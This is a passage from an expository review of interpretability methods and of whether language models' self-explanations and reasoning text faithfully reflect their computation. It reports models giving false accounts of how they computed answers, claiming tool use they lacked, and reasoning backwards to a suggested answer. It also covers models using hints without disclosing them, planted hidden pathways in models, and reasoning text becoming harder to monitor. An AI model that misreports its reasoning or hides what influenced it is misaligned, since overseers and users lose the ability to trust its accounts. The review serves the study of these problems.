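Researchers can also start from a unit and look for a concept that fits it. They find the inputs that activate the unit most and label it with whatever those inputs share. Feature visualisation generates such an input by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to increase the unit's activation. The model's concept may not match the human concept its label names. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) describes an image classifier that associated dumbbells with the arm that lifts them and had not learned them as an independent concept.

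Many units respond to several unrelated things, so no single label fits them. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find better pieces to label. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a large dictionary of features:

h ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(h) · dᵢ

Each feature has a direction dᵢ in activation space, and fᵢ(h) is how active the feature is on the current input. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and the use of many features at once, so most fᵢ are zero for any one input. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), these features can be easier to interpret than individual neurons, but they are not a unique decomposition of the model's activity. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists several failures of the method, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and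 features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random seed. A well-labelled feature may therefore reflect one of several ways to divide the same activations.

### Why a probe can succeed for the wrong reason

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model encodes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this with meaningless labels. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition, and trained the same kinds of probe on those labels. A probe can get these labels right only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

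A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 percent on the real parts of speech and 92.8 percent on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2 percent. The probes did about equally well on the real task, but the linear probe's score is better evidence about ELMo because that probe is less able to memorise. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one seems to encode a property best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2 percent) than on its second (96.6 percent), but their selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 points) than on the first (26.0 points).

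The control also has flaws. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control task always gives it the same label. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) questioned whether the control measures only the probe. They ran it on the language model GPT-2, then again after replacing GPT-2's parameters with random ones. A neural-network probe's accuracy on the meaningless labels fell from 69.6 to 45.7 percent, so that accuracy also depends on how easily a probe can identify words from the model's activations.

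Researchers still use controls, but now design them to test for the shortcut a probe is likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying an internal state from a model's reasoning text into another run will recover the right answer. Copying works more often with states from early in the text, so a probe could do well by using position alone. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes did better than their controls.

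A probe can beat a control and still rely on a shortcut, because the property may correlate with something else that the model encodes. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, point out that many words nearly always belong to one grammatical category, so a probe could predict the category from the word's identity even if the model didn't represent categories. They reverse the procedure, using word identity, grammar and other features to predict the activations. If leaving out grammar makes the prediction worse, grammar accounts for something that the other features don't. In their tests, grammar and vocabulary each contributed independently. They add that this method, too, only observes the model and can't show what role a feature has in its computation.

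A probe can also reach the right answer by elimination. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tested whether language models represent the path they do not choose in a simple symbolic environment. In an exploratory test, identifying the chosen option could be enough to determine the answer about the unchosen one. Sion then built pairs of environments in which the choice and the information about the candidates stayed the same but the unchosen path differed. The probe's accuracy on these pairs was 0.521, which was not significantly different from chance (0.5). This doesn't show that the model had no representation of the other path, since a different probe might find one.

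### Information the model had no use for

Even a probe that reads exactly the intended property may find information the model doesn't need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. The researchers then probed the trained models with sentences in both tenses.

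The simplest model added up the vectors for the words in a sentence. A probe recovered tense from it with 82.2 percent accuracy, compared with 82.4 percent when the same kind of model had trained on an equal amount of data with mixed tenses. Guessing would have scored 50 percent. Results were similar for more complex models, and for probes of whether the subject or object was singular or plural.

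Much of the information came from the word vectors, already trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started this simple model from random word vectors instead, using the full training data, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 83.7 to 60.1 percent, which is still above chance. In synthetic tests, models also encoded properties that appeared in the data only as random noise. So if an analyst finds marital status in the bank's network, the network may have learned to use it. But the information may also have come with a component trained for another purpose, or the network may have preserved it from the application form.

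### Amnesic probing

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a property by removing it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied the method to BERT, a language model that predicts words in a sentence. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to read the property from the activations.
2. Remove the direction the probe uses. If w is that direction, with length 1, replace h with h′ = h − (w · h)w. Then w · h′ = 0, so this probe can no longer tell one case from another.
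3. Train a new probe on the changed activations. It may find the property along another direction, so remove that as well, and repeat until a linear probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the changed activations to the rest of the model and measure how its predictions change.
5. Start again from the original activations, remove the same number of random directions, and compare the damage.

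The random removal is necessary because almost any large change to the activations will harm the model. Elazar and colleagues also checked whether they had removed too much. They restored the removed property as an explicit label and retrained the final step of the model. If performance recovered, the loss of that property was enough to explain the damage.

Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 percent of words correctly. The figure is so high because its input included the word it was predicting. The table gives BERT's accuracy after each removal, in percent.

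| Property | Probe's accuracy | Guessing the most common label | BERT without the property | BERT without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
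| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could detect the start and end of phrases well, but removing this information made BERT's predictions very slightly better. Removing part-of-speech information hurt predictions much more than removing random directions did. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy barely correlated with how much removal hurt predictions (about 0.09), although six properties are too few to establish much about the general relationship.

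The phrase result applies only to the step after BERT's final layer, because the researchers removed the information there. BERT may have used phrase boundaries earlier. In a separate test that hid the word from BERT, removing phrase-boundary information from some of the middle layers reduced its accuracy.

That test also showed which predictions depended most on part-of-speech information. Without it, BERT's accuracy fell from 78.0 to 4.3 percent on conjunctions and from 82.3 to 16.6 percent on determiners, such as "the", but only from 42.9 to 34.3 percent on nouns. In some sentences BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". A probe's accuracy could not have revealed this, because it measures only how well the probe can read the information.

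The main objection to these results is that the procedure removes too much. Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions from 768-dimensional activations to make grammatical relations unreadable. It's not surprising that BERT then predicted few words correctly, or that restoring the grammatical labels raised its accuracy only to 73.8 percent.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the tests in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. In two of them, with the original removal method, removing random directions lowered accuracy more than removing the property did. BERT's accuracy was 8.7 percent with grammatical relations removed and 4.7 percent with random directions removed. For the 45 parts of speech, the figures were 14.6 and 4.9 percent. By the method's own standard, these two tests gave no evidence that BERT used the properties.

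The researchers then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per label. Each direction runs from the average activation of all other cases to that of cases with the label. Removing grammatical relations took 41 directions, compared with 779 projections for the original method in this repetition. BERT's accuracy was now 79.5 percent with grammatical relations removed and 94.0 percent with random directions removed instead. For the 45 parts of speech, accuracy was 65.4 percent, compared with 93.9 percent for random directions. For the 12 parts of speech, it was 86.9 percent, compared with 94.1 percent. LEACE, a method with a mathematical guarantee that it removes all linearly readable information about the property, gave the same pattern with smaller losses.

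The conclusion that BERT uses these properties still holds, but the original estimates of how much it uses them were far too high. Removing grammatical relations lowered performance by 87 points in the first experiment, but by 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. All three methods remove only information that a linear probe can detect. Elazar and colleagues found that later layers sometimes recovered a property after it was removed, and they warn against treating the removed information as identical to the abstract property.

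These accuracies are averages over many words, so they are of limited use for explaining one decision. If removing marital status from the bank's network changed two percent of decisions, the analyst would know that the network uses marital status, but would still have to check whether removing it changed the decision for a particular applicant.

### Activation patching

Activation patching, which He and colleagues used on their small recurrent networks, can be applied to a single case. Researchers copy some of the activations from a run on one input into a run on another, and see whether the output changes to match the first input. For example, a language model should continue "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" and "The key near the cabinet" with "is". If copying the activations at "keys" into the run with "key" makes the model prefer "are", those activations carried information about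 number that the rest of the model could use.

Researchers often report the result as the share of the difference that patching restores. Let m be the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". If m is 4 for the sentence with "keys", −4 for the sentence with "key", and 2 after patching, the share is (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.75.

Removal shows whether the model does worse without some information, and patching shows whether supplying that information is enough to change the output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends using them together. It considers evidence strong when patching restores a behaviour, removal destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect also appears on new examples. Researchers have built on such interventions to trace whole circuits, including some that do arithmetic.

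Patching can put a model into an internal state that no real input would produce, a weakness similar to that of LIME and SHAP, which run a model on inputs unlike real ones. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and real inputs always produce points on or inside a circle of radius r around zero. Combining the first number of (r, 0) with the second number of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. Grant and colleagues also found that three common methods produced activations unlike those from real inputs in practice, including one that replaced activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them.

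The departure is harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers. But it may activate a pathway that the model never uses on real inputs, and that pathway may happen to produce the answer the researcher expected.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how well researchers could detect this. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to seven billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test sentence, so the models behaved as before, but some interventions activated them. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to check which successful interventions had depended on them.

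Measuring how far a patched activation lies from natural ones did not reveal when an intervention had succeeded through a planted pathway. On a task about "he" and "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance. The interventions that used a planted pathway tended to look more natural than the others. Liu and Chen had more success with later layers, where they forced each unit to stay within its range on real inputs and measured how much of the model's decision disappeared. This detected most of the planted pathways that pushed individual units out of range, but it was much less reliable when only the combination of unit values was unusual.

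The risk was greatest when researchers searched for an intervention that worked. Distributed alignment search trains a direction in activation space so that swapping activations along it gives the expected answer. When Liu and Chen ran it on the "he" and "she" task in models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81 to 100 percent of its successes came mainly through those pathways. The search optimises for the expected answer, whether or not that answer comes through the model's usual mechanism.

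It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on later units being outside their natural range. On a grammatical task in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent did, but only when Liu and Chen barred the search from using the genuine signal. These figures suggest that simple patching is usually sound by this test, while results from an optimised search need more checking. The test could still miss pathways that keep every unit within its range.

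### What people learn from internal features

People who receive a concept explanation usually see a label, a few example inputs or a synthetic image, rather than these interventions. Researchers have tested whether such material helps people understand a unit, mostly by asking them to predict how active the unit will be.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first such test on units in the middle of an image classifier, reported in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Ten participants saw reference images that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82 percent of the time with synthetic feature visualisations, 92 percent with ordinary photographs, and close to the 50 percent expected by chance without references. A second experiment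 with 23 participants confirmed the advantage of photographs, and people with experience of such networks did no better than others.

The task was as easy as the researchers could make it, because one of the two new photographs activated the unit very strongly and the other very weakly. A participant could succeed by matching an overall theme. For example, if a unit responds to dog eyes, someone who thinks it responds to whole dogs will usually pick the right photograph.

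Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a test that could separate the two. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered a different square in each. Covering one square reduced the activation as much as possible, and covering the other reduced it as little as possible. Participants chose which copy activated the unit more. This is counterfactual simulation applied to a unit instead of the model's output.

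The 323 participants recruited online did only slightly better with explanations. Those who saw no reference images were right 60 percent of the time, those who saw feature visualisations 67 percent, and those who saw photographs or mixtures of the two between 66 and 67 percent. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have scored about 63 percent. Two of the researchers took the test and did only one to six percentage points better than the other participants, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores.

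A later study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), suggests that even the good results in the easy task reflect a narrow kind of understanding. The researchers collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people about 767 units in nine image models. With photographs as references, people were right about 80 percent of the time for every model, and newer models were no easier to understand than one from almost a decade earlier. The researchers then made the task harder for two of the models by choosing test photographs from the 99th percentile of the unit's activation instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic images as references it was close to chance.

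A unit is rarely at its maximum activation, so a label based on the nine photographs that activate it most strongly may be a poor guide to what it contributes to a decision about an ordinary picture. Borowski and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that units with easily understood features may be less important to a network than others. If so, choosing units that people can label would favour explanations of less important parts of the network.

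Researchers have begun to use similar tasks for sparse autoencoders. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study with 21 initial participants and two features from a model of bird photographs. One responded to leafless branches and the other to bodies of water. Participants saw five photographs with the most active areas marked, wrote down what they thought the feature responded to, and then predicted whether its activation on other images would be low, medium or high. The prediction step is useful because a vague label that sounds right will not give accurate predictions. But the task took an average of 25 minutes for only two features.

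Predicting activation tests whether people know what makes a feature active, but not whether they know how the feature affects the model's output. Suppose a bird classifier that uses these activations identifies a photograph as a duck. A participant may correctly name the water feature and predict that it is highly active, but the classifier might have relied on the shape of the bill. Checking whether the water feature mattered would require removing it and running the classifier again. None of these four studies asked participants to predict the model's output after such a change.

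## When a language model explains itself, does it report its own computation?

People can also ask a language model why it gave an answer, and its reply, in ordinary sentences, is called a self-explanation. A self-explanation can't have influenced the answer because it comes afterward, whereas reasoning text comes before the answer and can influence it. Chat products often show only a summary of the reasoning text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats free-text explanations and reasoning text as different forms of explanation. It also separates faithfulness and plausibility from utility, which is whether an explanation helps people do what they are trying to do.

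### An explanation of 36 + 59

Interpretability researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's earlier language models, adds 36 and 59. They used a second network to re-express the model's activations as features, much as a sparse autoencoder does. They then calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered later features and the output. The resulting graph had two main paths, which ran in parallel:

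- One path estimated the rough size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other path found the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activated a feature for a sum ending in 5, as if the model had looked it up in a memorised table.

The model answered 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it got this answer, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They repeated the tracing on the conversation that included this question and found the same two paths, with no sign of carrying.

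They also tested the last-digit path by intervening on it. The features for 6 and 9 are active in many other contexts, including a citation where the model has to work out a journal's publication year from its volume number. When they replaced these features with the ones for 9 and 9, the year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the path supplies the last digit.

Training taught the model to add by adjusting its parameters until it gave good answers, which produced the two paths. But the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which usually describe carrying. Nothing in training required the explanation to match the paths. The explanation is plausible, and it has perfect fidelity on every sum the model gets right, because carrying gives the same answers.

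The graph leaves out part of the computation, including how the model decides which earlier words to attend to, so it can't completely rule out that something else contributes. But studies of other models have also found methods unlike the one people learn at school. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and proposed that the models add by manipulating these helices. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers.

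One traced sum cannot show how often self-explanations are wrong. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, proposed a score that researchers can compute for many answers. They replaced a few words in a question so that its answer changed. They then used activation patching to restore the original activations, one word position and layer at a time, and recorded how much each restoration raised the probability of the original answer. This produced a grid of effects, C_a. Doing the same for the model's explanation produced a second grid, C_e. The score is the cosine similarity of the two grids:

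score = (C_a · C_e) / (|C_a| |C_e|)

The score is high when the same activations matter, in similar proportions, for the answer and the explanation. On a set of commonsense questions, the chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 models scored higher than the versions without chat training: 25 versus 13 out of 100 for the smallest model, 39 versus 18 for the middle one, and 37 versus 34 for the largest.

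A rival score, which compares SHAP values instead, was 89 for the middle chat model and 15 for the largest, although Yeo and colleagues had scored the two almost equally. Neither score measures whether the explanation is true. Haiku's answer and its explanation about carrying both depend on the numbers 36 and 59, so they could have similar grids even though the explanation is false.

### Text that takes part in the computation

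Reasoning text has a better claim to reflect a model's reasoning, because the model uses it to produce the answer. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. If Sₖ is the text so far and M is the model, each step adds one token:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

The symbol ⊕ means that the new token goes at the end. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, point out that only the text carries information from one step to the next. Models cache earlier activations to save time, but the cache contains only what the model could recompute from the text.

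Levy and colleagues compare writing reasoning text to solving a problem on a whiteboard when your memory is wiped every ten seconds. In each interval you can read the board and add one word. You would write down what you needed to continue, but you might do several calculations in your head and write only the result. You might also use abbreviations only you understood. A visitor could easily misread the board, even though you couldn't have solved the problem without it. The researchers conclude that we should treat reasoning text as stored state, not as an explanation.

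The team that traced Haiku's addition found that the model's written reasoning only sometimes matches its computation. When one problem required the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it was 0.8, and the graph showed that it had worked out the square root of 64. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the graph suggested that it had guessed.

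The researchers then gave the model the cosine problem again and told it that someone had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph showed that it got this number by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested a different final answer, the model changed its working to reach that answer. The same change made no difference to the square root. A reader who saw only the text would have had little reason to trust the working in one problem more than in the other.

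### Hints the model uses but does not mention

Researchers can test for this kind of omission without tracing a model's internals. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, they conclude that the hint influenced it and check whether the reasoning text acknowledges the hint.

The best-known version, by Chen and colleagues (2025), used six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts their results. When a hint had influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. When reinforcement learning made a model exploit hints more often, the model acknowledged them less than 2 percent of the time.

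Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each kind of hint, which always pointed to a wrong option. The models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times. Another language model judged that the reasoning text acknowledged the hint as a basis for the answer in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended little on model size. It also varied with the kind of hint. The table leaves out the sixth kind, which only changed the order of the options.

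| What the hint told the model | Influenced answers whose reasoning text acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% |
| A tag attached to the question gives this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone found this option in the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

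These rates don't show that newer models are more faithful than older ones. DeepSeek-R1 was tested in both experiments and scored 74.8 percent in Young's, almost double its earlier rate. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, and the model may have been updated.

The choice of judge also mattered within Young's experiment. A second procedure first searched the reasoning text for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgement. It gave an acknowledgement rate of 97.3 percent for the professor hint, instead of 53.9 percent. The difference is large because a model can mention the professor and then present its answer as independent work. A reader would then know that the hint was there but not that it had changed the answer.

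People who see only the final answer learn even less. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6 percent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young calls this systematic suppression, but the prompt only asked the models to select an option, so some may have just given a short answer.

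A summary of reasoning text can also leave out a hint that the text mentions, and even an accurate summary can't restore a hint that the text left out. Outsiders often can't compare the summary with the original. Developers have reasons to withhold the original, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), since competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information.

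### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint experiments set too strict a standard. A short text can't describe everything that influenced an answer, so leaving out a hint may make the text incomplete without making the rest of it false. In their own hint experiment on three small language models, at least 80 percent of the reasoning texts did not acknowledge the hint. They then asked whether those texts had still contributed to the answers.

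To find out, they mixed inputs and reasoning texts from different runs. Let x be the question, xₕ the question with the hint, c the reasoning text the model wrote without the hint, and cₕ the text it wrote with the hint. Let p be the probability the model then gives to the hinted option. The two effects are averages over many questions:

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

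For example, suppose p is 0.10 for the plain question with its own reasoning text. It rises to 0.30 if we add the hint but keep that text, and to 0.35 if we remove the hint but use the text the model wrote with it. The direct effect is then 0.20. The indirect effect is 0.25, because the text written with the hint makes the hinted option more likely even when the hint is gone.

For the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, although the reasoning texts didn't acknowledge the hint. In some cases it was larger than the direct effect. The texts therefore helped determine the models' answers, rather than just justifying answers already reached.

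This is good evidence that the text is part of the computation, but the text can still be a poor explanation. Suppose a bank's loan assistant sees a note that the branch manager wants an application rejected. It writes a few sentences about the applicant's debts and then rejects the application. Those sentences may well have contributed to the decision, since the assistant might have made the same one after reading them even without the note. But the applicant would never learn that the assistant wrote them because of the note. The indirect effect here measures how much the note influences the decision through sentences that don't mention it.

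Zaman and Srivastava also found that a model may acknowledge a hint if it gets enough attempts. When they sampled 16 reasoning texts per question, one model had a nearly 90 percent chance of mentioning the professor at least once, while the other two had a chance below 50 percent. Extra attempts made little difference for any of the three models when the hint was hidden in metadata or in black squares beside an option. This suggests that some omissions happen by chance and others are more systematic. A user normally sees only one text and can't tell which kind of omission it contains.

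Their automatic judge was also inaccurate. Human annotators confirmed only 36 percent of the acknowledgements it flagged, and it detected only 31 percent of the genuine ones. They repeated two of their other tests using only texts that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions did not change.

### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

Even when reasoning text is part of the model's computation, readers may misunderstand how it contributes. Levy and colleagues cite one of their earlier experiments, in which people could not identify which steps in a text had influenced later ones.

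The experiment used grade-school maths problems and reasoning texts from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. The researchers split each text into sentences. To test whether one sentence influenced a later one, they deleted the earlier sentence and had the model write the later one again. They removed all randomness from the model's choice of words so that only the deletion could change the result. A language model then rated how similar the new sentence was to the original. If the two differed enough, the researchers counted the deleted sentence as a cause of the later one.

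Eighty participants answered 50 questions based on these results. Each question showed a problem and the model's reasoning text up to a highlighted sentence. Participants had to say which one of four earlier sentences, if deleted, would have changed the highlighted sentence significantly. They also saw how the highlighted sentence would have begun after the deletion.

On average they were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and nobody scored above 48 percent. They spent nearly a minute on each question, and a background in science or engineering didn't help. Accuracy was 37.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9 percent for Qwen3-32B's. Participants often agreed with each other. On 25 of the questions at least half of them chose the same option, but that option was correct on only 40 percent of these questions. (The abstract gives 42 percent for questions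 with high agreement.)

The researchers take this as evidence of a fundamental gap between how people interpret reasoning text and how models use it. One of their examples suggests a narrower interpretation. In the problem, someone buys 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60 percent of that price. The model begins with "Okay, let's see," then calculates that every second glass costs $3, each pair costs $8, and eight pairs cost $64. The highlighted sentence is "Wait, is that right?"

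At least half of the participants thought this sentence depended on the calculation of the $3 price. The correct option was "Okay, let's see," because without that opening the model would have stated the total instead of questioning it. But the text had already reached $64, and the total depends on the $3 price, not on the opening words. Deleting the opening changed whether the model paused to check its work. That check is part of the model's reasoning in the causal sense, but it did not produce the number.

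Other features of the method could also make filler look important and calculations look unimportant:

- With randomness removed, the model always writes the most likely next word. If "Wait" and "Therefore" were almost equally likely, a trivial deletion could be enough to switch between them.
- The model can often recover a deleted fact from the original problem or from another sentence. Brom found the same difficulty with redundant words.
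- Grade-school problems are easy for these models, so they may not have needed much of the text in the first place.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of experiments that alter reasoning text. The results depend on how the model interprets the altered text, and the model may do some of its reasoning without writing it down.

Not every question in the experiment had this problem. In another, the highlighted sentence divides 16 by 4, the correct option is "Let me calculate 25% of 16", and most participants chose it. Participants scored below chance on Qwen3-32B's texts, which also suggests that they weren't choosing at random. They may have looked for sentences that supplied facts or numbers, while the deletion test marked other sentences as correct. The experiment shows that people can't predict which deletions will change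 a model's next sentence. It is weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model reached its answer, because the researchers didn't measure whether the deletions changed the answer.

### Problems that require reasoning text

The strongest argument for reading reasoning text as an explanation applies to hard problems. A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. If a problem needs more than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later, so the answer must depend on information in the text.

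Scalena and colleagues tested this on mathematics, logic and science problems, keeping only the runs in which reasoning text clearly improved the model's answer or its confidence. Without altering any sentence, they cut each text off after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and made the model answer immediately each time. In most runs, the model's confidence in its final answer jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary, and then stayed high.

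The sentences up to the boundary had much more effect than those after it. Before reaching the boundary, the models often favoured a different answer for a while. Google's Gemma 4 model reached it after only 13 to 23 percent of its reasoning text on average, depending on the set of problems, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent. Much of the remaining text consisted of doubts and double-checking, so a reader might think the model had not yet settled on an answer.

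In a further test on gpt-oss-20b, the researchers changed 20 percent of the numbers in part of the text. The answer stayed the same in 61 percent of runs when the changes came before the boundary and in 95 percent when they came after it. When they changed half the numbers, the figures were 27 and 72 percent. The comparison somewhat favours the later text, because the model could still read the correct earlier part when the later part was corrupted, but could not read a correct later part when the earlier part was corrupted. Corrupting half the numbers in the later text still changed 28 percent of answers, so that text can affect the answer even if the model did not need it.

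So reasoning text can be necessary for an answer, at least up to a point. Levy and colleagues accept this but deny that it makes the text an explanation. Their example is a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program calculates each number from all the earlier ones. To get 42, it multiplies them in pairs and adds the results:

1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42

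The program can't continue without the earlier numbers, but the list doesn't show the multiplication. The program could also add 10 to every number it stores and subtract 10 before using it. The list would then read 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, which would work just as well for the program but mislead anyone who assumed these were the numbers it uses.

A language model could in principle use a private code of this kind, and Levy and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained to write irrelevant reasoning text still answered accurately. But when a model uses words in their ordinary sense, a reader can check its intermediate results and see where it used them. If a longer problem required 36 + 59, for example, Haiku might write 95 and use it in the next step. The text still wouldn't reveal the two paths that produced the number, and if it described carrying, that description would be false.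 Hard problems may therefore force a model to write down its results, but not to describe how it got from one to the next.

The argument also covers fewer problems as models become able to do more without writing. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra can complete a "greatly expanded" set of tasks with no reasoning text, and that its reasoning text is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Davies and Bearman write that press reports suggest the model passes information repeatedly through some of its layers before it writes, and that OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this. They propose that developers give qualified outsiders access to the original reasoning text and to details of each model's architecture, so they can check whether the model still needs the text. They also want developers to publish scores for how faithful the reasoning text is. They reviewed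 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none currently reports everything they recommend.

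## If an explanation helps people predict a model, has it captured the reasoning?

People can test an explanation by using it to predict what the model will do, even if they cannot see the model's activations or original reasoning text. Suppose the bank's model rejects an applicant, and the stated reason is a short credit history. Someone who believes this should expect a similar applicant with a long history to have a better chance of approval, and the bank can check by running the model on such an applicant. Ratings of trust or satisfaction do not test the explanation against the model's behavior. Prediction is therefore more likely to track faithfulness than the other measures researchers use with people.

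Researchers disagree about whether helping people predict a model shows that an explanation is faithful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure faithfulness by prediction, reasoning that a faithful explanation should help readers predict the model's answers to similar questions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes prediction as a measure of practical usefulness, not of faithfulness to the model's internals. Both use the term simulatability for how well someone can predict a model's outputs with the help of its explanations.

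A faithful explanation may still not help people predict a model. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful account of it, yet hardly anyone could use them to predict an output. So when people fail to predict a model, the explanation they were given may be unfaithful, or it may be faithful but too hard to use.

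### When an explanation gives away the answer

In the simplest version of forward simulation, a participant sees an input, reads an explanation of the model's output on that input, and predicts the output. The explanation can reveal the output, a problem called answer leakage. For example, LIME's display includes the probability the model gave, and a written explanation might end with "so the model refused the loan." Participants can then get every answer right by reading it from the explanation, even if the reasons it gives are false.

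In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) found three earlier studies in which participants predicted a model's outputs for the same inputs that had been explained to them. They designed two tests that avoid this. In the forward simulation test, participants studied explanations for some inputs and then predicted the model's outputs for different ones. In the counterfactual simulation test, participants saw an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predicted the output for an edited version of that input.

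*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) proposes a correction for tests that keep the same inputs. A second model tries to predict the output from the explanation alone, and if it succeeds, the explanation counts as leaking. The researchers then calculate the gain in accuracy separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and give the two results equal weight:

adjusted gain = ½ · (gain with leaking explanations + gain with non-leaking explanations)

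For example, suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 40 points, while the other 20 lower it by 10 points. The ordinary average is a gain of 30 points, but the adjusted gain is 15 because leaking explanations count for half of the result instead of 80%. The researchers don't consider leakage a fault in itself. A good reason for rejecting a loan will often reveal that the model rejected it.

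### A controlled test with people

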